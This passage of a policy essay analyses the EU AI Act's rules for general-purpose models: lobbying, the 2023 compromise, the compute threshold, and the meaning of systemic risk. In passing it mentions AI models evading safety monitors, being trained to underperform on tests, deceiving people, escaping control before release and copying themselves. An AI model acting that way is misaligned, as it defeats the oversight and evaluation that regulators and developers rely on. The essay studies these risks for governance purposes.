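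Aleph Alpha had similar access. Between June and November 2023, it met twelve times with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Andrulis also met the whole cabinet at its August retreat. In papers obtained by the German campaign group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should regulate the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government later took the same position.

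Aleph Alpha had a small lobbying operation. In the German parliament's lobby register, it reported spending between €30,001 and €40,000 on lobbying in 2023 and employing the equivalent of 0.35 full-time lobbying staff (Bundestag (2025)). It had influence because the government saw it as a national champion, backed by money from SAP and Bosch. In April 2023, an internal memo at Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media attention. Some of the twelve meetings may have been about investment or public contracts rather than the Act.

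In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards that Europe needed innovation-friendly rules for AI, "including general purpose AI". Less than two weeks before the non-paper's release, the main German and French employers' associations also wrote to the negotiators to oppose the tiers, according to Table.Media.

Corporate Europe Observatory also reported in November 2023 that, of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had registered that year, 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten. The group's 2024 article put the corporate share for 2023 at 78%. By either figure, companies were much better represented than other groups. But the meetings were about AI in general and were with the Commission,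 not with the governments that wanted to remove the rules, so they are weak evidence of how the non-paper came about.

In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would offer Mistral's models on its servers. This embarrassed those who had defended Mistral as a European alternative to the American companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work", and Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that they took place while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front.

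The overlap is a good reason to doubt Mistral's claim to speak for European independence, but it is weaker evidence that Microsoft directed the lobbying. In October Microsoft had asked for rules that covered only the most capable models, while Mistral opposed regulating any model. Mistral also had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and the €15 million was small compared with the €105 million it had already raised.

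After the December 2023 deal, both start-ups said they could accept the Act. Mensch called it "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis spoke of "significant improvements on the finish line". In March 2025, Mensch still thought the Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but workable (Bertuzzi, 2025). That July, Mistral joined a call to postpone the Act for two years, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported.

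Neither company appears to have discussed extinction in making its case. Mensch did not mention it when he compared his models to a programming language, and Corporate Europe Observatory describes Aleph Alpha's lobbying as being about competitiveness and the difference between models and applications. Mensch's remark that nothing in the models' behaviour justified new rules implies that he saw no catastrophic risk in the language models of 2023, but it doesn't show what he expected from later ones.

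### Did talk of extinction help large companies?

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the focus on existential risk was "useful to Big Tech firms". In its view, the subject gave executives access to leading politicians, let companies look virtuous by making voluntary commitments about the distant future, and distracted from the harm AI was already doing. Bareis similarly accused technology executives of using an alarmist story about social disruption to pressure regulators.

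The large companies' conduct in the 2023 negotiations does not fit some critics' suspicion that they want strict safety rules in order to keep out competitors. The tier for very capable models would have given Google, OpenAI and Microsoft a chance to support costly rules that few newcomers could meet. But Google wanted only a voluntary code. Microsoft accepted binding rules for such models, but had tried to keep independent experts out of them.

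The companies' opposition to binding rules fits more easily with Corporate Europe Observatory's own claim, since a company that wants credit for worrying about extinction without the costs would favour voluntary commitments. Some evidence suggests that such commitments weakened the case for law. After warning of extinction in September, von der Leyen called on companies to commit voluntarily to the Act's principles. The three governments then used the G7's voluntary principles as a model for self-regulation. On 27 November, six industry organisations asked that any duties for foundation models take account of international forums and leave room for "co-regulation", according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Talk of extreme risk had helped to create some of these international initiatives, so it may have given opponents of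 binding rules a respectable alternative.

The evidence that talk of extinction served to distract from present harms is weaker. Companies lobbied directly against duties that addressed present harms, without needing to change the subject to extinction. In Corporate Europe Observatory's own documents, Microsoft calls the disclosure of copyrighted training data "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google calls it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". A debate about extreme risks may have made Microsoft's wish to regulate only the most capable models sound more reasonable, but that wish also followed from an ordinary interest in fewer rules.

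In November, Hinton, Bengio and the Future of Life Institute, who had warned about extinction, still disagreed with the companies and wanted binding duties for developers. So did Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak and others who cared most about present harms, and whose April brief had 57 further signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. If warnings about extinction had drawn attention away from present harms, the result would most likely have been a law with strict rules for frontier models and none for other models, but the non-paper contained no strict rules for either.

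The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft met European leaders in 2023, and Google's Sundar Pichai met three European commissioners in one day. The risk of extinction may have interested the politicians, but they would have wanted to meet the people behind ChatGPT and its rivals anyway. Mistral and Aleph Alpha gained access to the French president and the German chancellor by offering Europe an AI industry of its own.

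### Parliament's counter-offer

Parliament's negotiators were angry about the non-paper. Control AI quoted an unnamed Parliament official who called it a "declaration of war" and compared it to a climate law that left out oil companies. The MEPs handling the Act cancelled a meeting planned for 20 November. The Spanish presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep looking for an agreement.

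A week later, at a technical meeting on 27 November, Parliament's negotiators offered a compromise. They accepted a code of conduct in principle, as long as the Act also contained basic duties, such as giving other companies the technical information they needed to comply. Models that posed systemic risks would have to meet binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental standards. The AI Office could examine the documentation and evaluate the models itself. They also suggested that the EU could update the criteria for telling models apart as the technology changed, and that models used in basic research could be exempt.

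This at least partly answered the objection to untested rules, since the criteria would no longer be fixed. By then, Parliament was insisting on binding rules because of systemic risk, while it was willing to leave much of the rest to a code. But the negotiators did not explain what they meant by systemic risk, and environmental standards have little to do with extinction.

The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. It represented the Council, where three of the largest governments opposed anything more. It also needed a new mandate from the member states' ambassadors, who were due to discuss one on 1 December. The Commission had meanwhile drafted its own compromise text.

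## The December 2023 compromise: a compute threshold and extra duties

On 19 November 2023, the day after France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper, the Commission sent the other negotiators a compromise text. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". It kept stricter treatment for the riskiest models but proposed codes of practice for them, so the text included part of each side's position.

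The deadlock continued at the technical meeting of 27 November. The negotiators reached agreement at the last trilogue of the year, held from 6 to 8 December, which Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon. They settled the rules for models during the first night and spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, wrote in Social Europe's *The AI Act* that the negotiators had faced 21 open issues and that it was unclear which concessions they had traded. Parliament may have conceded on models to gain something on policing, or the other way round.

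### What each side gained and gave up

*The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the tiers in the final text as a compromise between Parliament and the governments behind the non-paper.

| | Article 28b, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | All models | All models, but only a model card | All models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
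| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | Left to codes of conduct | Models with systemic risk |
| Testing | All models, with outside experts as one suggested method | Red-teaming as a possible item in the model card | Models with systemic risk, including red-teaming |
| Training data | Checks for bias, and a summary of copyrighted material for generative models | No separate duty | Summary of training content and a copyright policy for all models |
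| Interpretability and corrigibility | All models | No duty | No duty |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover (committee version) | None at first | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Parliament won binding rules and higher fines. It also got most of what it had demanded on 27 November for models with systemic risk, except that environmental standards were reduced to a duty to document energy use. But most developers no longer had to look for risks to health or democracy, or check their training data for bias. In that respect, people worried about present harms lost more than people worried about catastrophes, because the duties that survived only for the most capable models were the ones the second group cared about most. The exception was copyright, where the negotiators adopted additional requirements for every model even though, Agence Europe reported, six industry organisations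 had objected to them in late November.

The three governments gave up their principle that the Act should regulate applications rather than models. In return, they got light duties for most developers, a code of practice and an exemption for many open-source models. Gstrein and colleagues mention rumours that the negotiators included the exemption to favour European companies such as Mistral.

Ponce Del Castillo called the whole Act "a deregulatory regulation", citing Commissioner Breton's description of it as a launch pad for European start-ups. Her view fits the rules for ordinary models, which are much weaker than Article 28b, but it fits the upper tier less well because developers of the most capable models had no such duties before.

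France was still unhappy, and three days after the deal President Macron warned that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Germany hesitated too, but announced its support at the end of January 2024. France could not stop the Act alone, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. France gave its approval on the condition that the EU apply the rules in a way that protected trade secrets and did not overburden developers.

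### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 contains the duties that all providers share, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises them. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
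- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Under Article 54, providers outside the EU also need a representative inside it.

These duties would help a small firm that rents a model and turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants. The firm can now find out where the training data came from and how the developer selected them, which it needs for its own paperwork. But the developer does not have to remove any bias the firm discovers. The negotiators kept the part of Article 28b that gives small firms information from large ones, but dropped most of the part that would have required better models.

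The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model is normally general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. However, a model can meet these criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so ordinary fine-tuning does not make it one.

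Developers who publish a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This outcome is close to what LAION requested in 2023, which was lighter treatment of small open models and closer attention to dangerous ones.

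### How a model enters the upper tier

A general-purpose model can enter the upper tier in two ways under Article 51 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page). The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning measured abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

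Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Training takes considerable planning, according to *Recital 112* (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), and companies reserve the necessary computers long before it ends. The second condition therefore means the Commission can learn about a model before anyone has tested what it can do.

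With the notification, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If it does not, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so arguing does not delay them. The European Commission's *Article 52* page also covers models that the Commission designated itself. Their providers can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

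The Commission designates models using seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five are the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, and results in capability tests. The other two measure reach, by counting the businesses and individuals in the EU that use the model. The Act presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users have access. This figure comes from the Spanish presidency's separate tier for systems used at scale, and it fits a concern about market reach better than a fear of catastrophe.

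Gstrein and colleagues find these criteria vague and the compute threshold "overly precise". They suspect that the legislators stopped considering technical details and simply gave the authorities a way to start investigating the biggest models. That may be right, but it is a weak objection, because the threshold determines who has to notify the Commission. For that purpose, a precise number is more useful than a careful description of dangerous abilities that developers could interpret for themselves.

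### Extra duties, codes and fines

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack.

The duty to protect the model matters for catastrophic risk because a developer whose model is stolen can no longer apply any safeguard that depends on monitoring how customers use it. The duty to assess risks covers those that stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use, according to the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. People who feared loss of control had argued that the danger could begin before release.

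Yet these duties apply only if the provider places the model on the EU market. According to the Commission's FAQ, that includes using the model internally when the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that used a very capable model only for its own research might fall outside the Act. The Spanish plan already had this gap, and the negotiators only partly closed it.

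The Act is also less strict on testing than the Spanish presidency's plan. The presidency wanted approved outsiders to red-team the most capable models before release. Article 55 lets providers do the testing themselves. The negotiators also did not define how far a provider must reduce a risk or when it must not release a model.

They left such questions to codes of practice under Article 56. The AI Office organises the drafting, and following a code is voluntary. Providers can use a code to show compliance until there are official European standards. Those that refuse must convince the Commission that they comply in some other way. If a code had not been ready in time or had been inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. A provider that ignores the code still has the legal duties it explains, which would not have been the case under the non-paper.

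Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches. The limit is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €30 million, it is €15 million, or half its turnover, although a fine must also be proportionate. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since then the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

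### Calculating training compute

A common estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, has an estimated training compute of 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the threshold, so its provider has only the basic duties. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, needs about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the threshold. The law treats this model as having systemic risk, so its provider cannot use the open-source exemption.

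The smaller model would cross the line if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It would probably improve a little, but there is no reason to think it would suddenly become dangerous at that point, and any numerical threshold has this weakness.

The formula gives only a first estimate. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should count only the parameters used. The drafters also wrote in a recital that developers should include the compute used for later work to improve a model, such as fine-tuning and producing artificial training data.

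### Why 10²⁵ and not 10²⁶

On 30 October 2023, US President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report their safety tests to the government for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold was ten times lower, at 10²⁵. In December 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Google's Gemini Ultra had probably used somewhat more. Both were above the EU's threshold but below the American one, which no known model had reached.

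In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission justified the threshold by saying that it caught the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Gemini, and that people did not yet understand such models well enough to rule out systemic risks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model of this size cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies made such models.

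Like the Spanish presidency's reasoning in October, this is close to a catastrophic-risk argument. But the threshold also suited industrial policy, because it spared every European developer for the time being. Industrial policy alone would have favoured the US figure of 10²⁶, which would have protected Mistral for longer. The negotiators' choice of the lower EU figure is some evidence that they wanted the duties to apply to existing models, even if this would later burden European firms. The EU threshold was still less strict than the 10²⁴ that Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had suggested in October.

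The upper tier has since grown. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, including, by its estimates, Mistral Large 2. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the law has not yet forced any changes to the 2023 version of GPT-4.

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can only guess how much the newest models needed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law on frontier AI,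 but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. That is the threshold the EU agreed on in December 2023. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that at least some of them are between the two thresholds.

### Does compute measure danger?

On the day of McCandlish's disclosure, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. If better methods now matter more than larger training runs, a developer can produce a more dangerous model without using more compute.

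*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many capability tests on one scale, estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities. But even with much slower progress, models as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023 would eventually fall below a fixed compute threshold.

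Some improvements hardly depend on the first, main stage of training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, describes Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. After that stage they were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. GPT-4.5 was better than all three at predicting text but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

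Kaplan was criticising a proposal to limit models by their skill at prediction, not the EU's threshold. The Act counts compute from every stage of training, including reinforcement learning. But a small amount of well-designed reinforcement learning could make a model much more capable while adding very little compute. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the laws on frontier AI were written on the assumption that capability comes from larger first-stage training, while companies were turning to models that spend more time reasoning about each answer. The compute a model uses while answering doesn't count towards the threshold, even if it makes the model much more capable.

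These are good reasons not to rely on compute alone, but weaker reasons to abandon it. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) feared that dangerous models might need less compute than expected. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guessed that a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest methods. If he is roughly right, the EU's threshold remains well below the compute needed for the most capable models of 2026, and the danger of missing such a model is a problem for later years.

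Nesov had also overestimated the compute behind some earlier Claude models, and lowered his figures after the disclosure. The Commission depends on companies to report when they cross the threshold, and Nesov's errors show that even well-informed outsiders may estimate compute too inaccurately to notice when a company fails to report.

Kaplan would prefer instead to combine a score for capability after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Act already leaves room for some of this. Classification under Article 51 depends on a model's capabilities, which the Commission may measure with "indicators and benchmarks", and compute only creates a presumption. But benchmark results, unlike estimates of compute, are available only once a model exists, and a developer might train a model to perform badly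 on the tests.

### ESM3, a model that may be too specialised

A dangerous model might escape the extra duties for reasons other than compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model from the American company EvolutionaryScale that works with proteins instead of words. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and it predicts the missing parts. Scientists can use this to design medicines and vaccines, but someone else might use it to alter a dangerous protein so that existing vaccines no longer work against it.

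Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing a pathogen. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the pathogen, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that no experiment has confirmed them. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the danger, partly because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. Their analysis is therefore a reason to test ESM3, as Article 55 would require, but it does not establish that the model is dangerous.

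Article 55 probably does not apply to ESM3, however. It covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a general-purpose model has to display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not specify whether many tasks within biology are enough. One recital supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But the examples in the next recital are text, audio, images and video. The Commission's guidelines require the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video, and they list models of "physical systems" among the exclusions.

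Qureshi and colleagues add that even the smallest version, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeds the guidelines' threshold of 10²³. That figure is almost certainly a mistake. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they mention, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ for its largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's own service, with safety filters. The downloadable version therefore seems to fall short of the guidelines' compute criterion as well as their language criterion. This makes the gap wider than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, because dropping the language criterion alone would not bring in the version that worries them most.

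Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered the largest ESM3. The EU's negotiators had such models in mind too, since Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider. But they attached the annex to the category of general-purpose models, which was first created for models so versatile that nobody could assign them a risk class. If catastrophic misuse had been their main concern from the start, they probably would not have required a model to be good at many things before considering whether it was dangerous.

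### Can the Commission correct the threshold?

Defenders of the threshold usually reply to critics that the Commission can correct misclassifications. The provider of a large but harmless model can tell the Commission so, and has an incentive to. The Commission can also designate a small but very capable model, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This second correction is less dependable because a developer has no incentive to report that its model should carry more duties, so the Commission or the panel would have to discover it.

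The Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model below the threshold, and in 2026 Qureshi and colleagues were still proposing that it designate ESM3. That would be legally awkward because the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that it could read "generality" more broadly and then revise its guidelines, which do not bind the courts and can be changed without Parliament or the Council. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous specialised models directly would be a surer solution, but it would require another legislative procedure.

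The Commission must also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, a change to an existing law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The threshold from December 2023 still applied on 27 July 2026.

It is unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the compute threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since developers now need less compute for the same abilities. But the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which have improved greatly. A model that only equals the GPT-4 of 2023 is no longer near the frontier, so its developer could argue against having the extra duties. Many such arguments would be a reason to raise the threshold.

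This comparison fits the catastrophic-risk argument poorly, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out. The Commission offers a partial defence in its questions and answers, which is that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, for example by learning to defend itself against what older ones can do. Such adaptation is plausible for phishing emails but much less so for a new disease.

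## What "systemic risk" means in the Act

Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so the definition of that term determines which dangers they have to look for. It is in Article 3(65), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, and has four parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
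- It must have a significant impact on the Union market.
- That impact must come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society as a whole, fundamental rights, safety, public security or public health.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

The Act never mentions human extinction, but extinction would clearly have the kinds of effects on public health, society as a whole and the Union market that the definition covers. Whether the risk of extinction counts as systemic depends mostly on the definition's wording about capabilities, foreseeability and the value chain.

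### Which risks qualify

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes three ways to read the word "specific" in the definition. On the strictest reading, a risk counts only if no weaker model poses the same type of risk. Hardly any risk would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. On the broadest reading, it is enough that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even one as common as writing text, so the definition could cover false and discriminatory answers. Hacker and colleagues would like the definition to be that broad, but they conclude that the law supports a reading in between, on which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. One of their reasons is that, according to recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

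Under this reading, catastrophic risks qualify as systemic more easily than most present harms. A new model poses a systemic risk if it gives an inexperienced attacker far more help with a biological weapon than older models do. Unfair treatment of job applicants does not count if the new model is just as unfair as its predecessor, even if it affects millions of people. Loss of control easily qualifies because it depends on abilities that weaker models lack.

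Hacker and colleagues object that less advanced models have already caused serious harm, for example by generating fake nude images. They want the Act to recognise that any general-purpose model can pose a systemic risk, and to state separately which developers have extra duties and why, for instance to spare small firms. This would describe present harms more accurately, but would not by itself protect anyone better.

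The condition about the Union market stems from the AI Act's legal basis. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows it to harmonise national rules to support the internal market. On a narrow reading, the condition would exclude discrimination that hurts people without much affecting trade. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading that counts fundamental rights as part of the market, because EU law builds them into it. A pandemic would meet the condition on either reading, so here too the wording covers catastrophes more easily than present harms.

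On 28 November 2023, the Council of the European Union circulated a draft by the Spanish presidency that gave reach a larger role than the final Act does. The draft still had a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a model could also enter the upper tier simply because 10,000 European businesses had access to it. The negotiators removed this automatic route from the final Article 51, though the text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page still includes market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The removal brought the category closer to the catastrophic-risk argument, but it also spared the developers of popular, less capable models, so it is not clear evidence of either motive.

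The condition about the value chain best fits a flaw that spreads to every product built on a model, which was the Future of Life Institute's concern in 2022. It fits weapons less well, because a pathogen made with a model's help would spread through the population rather than the value chain. A developer that argued on this basis that the risk was not systemic would probably lose, since the same dangerous help would be available in every product built on the model.

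The hardest case is a model that escapes human control before its developer releases it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that a model may pose systemic risks during training, as it develops abilities that could let it deceive people or get around safety measures. Recital 110 supports this view, since it describes systemic risks as arising "along the entire lifecycle of the model". But a model that escaped before release would do its damage without passing through any value chain. A court could still include it on the ground that the definition only requires that a risk *can* spread through the value chain.

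### Can anyone foresee a catastrophe?

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It does not specify how to combine the two and sets no minimum probability, so a very unlikely disaster can still legally count as a risk.

Risk is harder to assess when the probability is unknown. Suppose a developer believes its model could help someone start a pandemic that would kill ten million people, but can only put the probability between one in a million and one in a thousand per year. Multiplying probability by severity gives between 10 and 10,000 expected deaths a year. These numbers are invented, but a real developer could easily face a range this wide, and the Act does not specify which end to use.

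For misuse, the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" hardly narrows the catastrophic-risk argument, which is meant to hold even when nobody knows the probability. The Act does not define the phrase and merely repeats it in Article 3(13), where foreseeable misuse is misuse that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". In ordinary language, people can foresee an event without knowing how likely it is. An architect can foresee that a building may catch fire and plan the exits without calculating the odds. Similarly, a developer who knows that some people want biological weapons can foresee that they may try to use a model to make them.

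The final definition excludes dangers that nobody has thought of yet, although part of the catastrophic-risk argument is that very capable models may surprise their developers. The draft of 28 November covered such dangers. It described models with systemic risk as ones whose outputs "may not be known and understood" at the time of release, and defined systemic risk by its "potential to cause serious negative impact", without requiring anyone to foresee it. The negotiators dropped both phrases. They also added fundamental rights, which concerned civil rights groups, to the list of harms, where the draft had mentioned national security, public policy and public health.

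Loss of control is a borderline case, because researchers had described it in detail but disagreed about whether it could happen. The public warnings may matter legally, because a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a danger that legislators named in recital 110 and that 28 countries and the EU had acknowledged at Bletchley.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk is a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do, not a measurable category. In Carey's view, the concept gives the appearance of regulation while leaving developers to decide what the risks are. The warning about developers is fair, since they have an interest in finding few risks. The argument about uncertainty is less damaging, because a duty to investigate is a sensible response when nobody knows how likely a harm is, and Article 55 requires developers to test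 their models.

### Where recital 110 got its wording

Legislators explained the definition in recital 110 (European Commission, *Recital 110*). They first listed major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, threats to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. They then listed dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", without naming the approaches.

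Two documents from the autumn of 2023 match this list. One is the G7's voluntary code for AI developers, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), which the Commission published on 30 October. The other is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued on 1 November. The table compares both with the recital and with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023.

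| Subject | Center for AI Safety | G7 code | Bletchley Declaration | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or catastrophe | "risk of extinction" | Not mentioned | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Same words as Bletchley |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Nuclear war and pandemics, as comparisons | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | Biotechnology, as an area of concern | Same words as the G7 |
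| Cyberattacks | Not mentioned | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Cybersecurity, as an area of concern | Same words as the G7 |
| Self-replicating models | Not mentioned | "making copies of themselves" or "training other models" | Not mentioned | Same words as the G7 |
| Bias | Not mentioned | "harmful bias and discrimination" | Fairness and "bias mitigation" | Same words as the G7 |
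| Threats to democracy | Not mentioned | "threats to democratic values and human rights" | Disinformation | Same words as the G7 |

The best evidence that the wording of recital 110 was copied from the G7 code is that both lack the same comma. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to test whether their models made it easier to develop, design, acquire or use weapons, and the list had a comma after "design". The G7 code and recital 110 both omit it, and two groups of drafters are unlikely to have made the same slip independently in otherwise almost identical phrases. A version of the recital that the Council of the European Union circulated in January 2024 was even closer to the G7 code. Both referred to the need to "devote attention" to these risks,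 where the final recital has "pay attention".

The items on cyberattacks, self-replication and the control of physical systems also come from the American commitments. Some of the most alarming language in the Act therefore originated in commitments that AI companies had accepted voluntarily, though only for models more powerful than GPT-4 and its competitors. The G7 added items on models that train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, and threats to democracy.

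Bletchley may have influenced the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as well as the recital. In the Declaration, governments described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Four weeks later, the Spanish presidency's draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, and this wording survived in Article 3(64). Both phrases could also come from an older source. Governments also wrote in the Declaration that such capabilities were "not fully understood", but this similarity is not evidence of Bletchley's influence, because the Spanish presidency had used nearly the same words two weeks before the summit.

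Copied wording proves that the drafters used these texts but does not show why they used them. The Center for AI Safety's statement shares no distinctive phrase with the recital. If it influenced the recital, it did so indirectly, by making governments more willing to hold a summit or discuss extreme risks in the G7. That kind of influence would not show up in a comparison of the texts.

The drafters copied the phrase about control from the Bletchley Declaration but not the warning of catastrophic harm in the same paragraph. The largest harm they described, again in the G7's words, is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". The recital's list is not exhaustive, so it does not exclude larger harms. But the drafters evidently wanted to include the dangers without repeating the claims about how large they might be. Borrowing from the Bletchley and G7 texts also had a political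 advantage, because France, Germany and Italy had already endorsed both.

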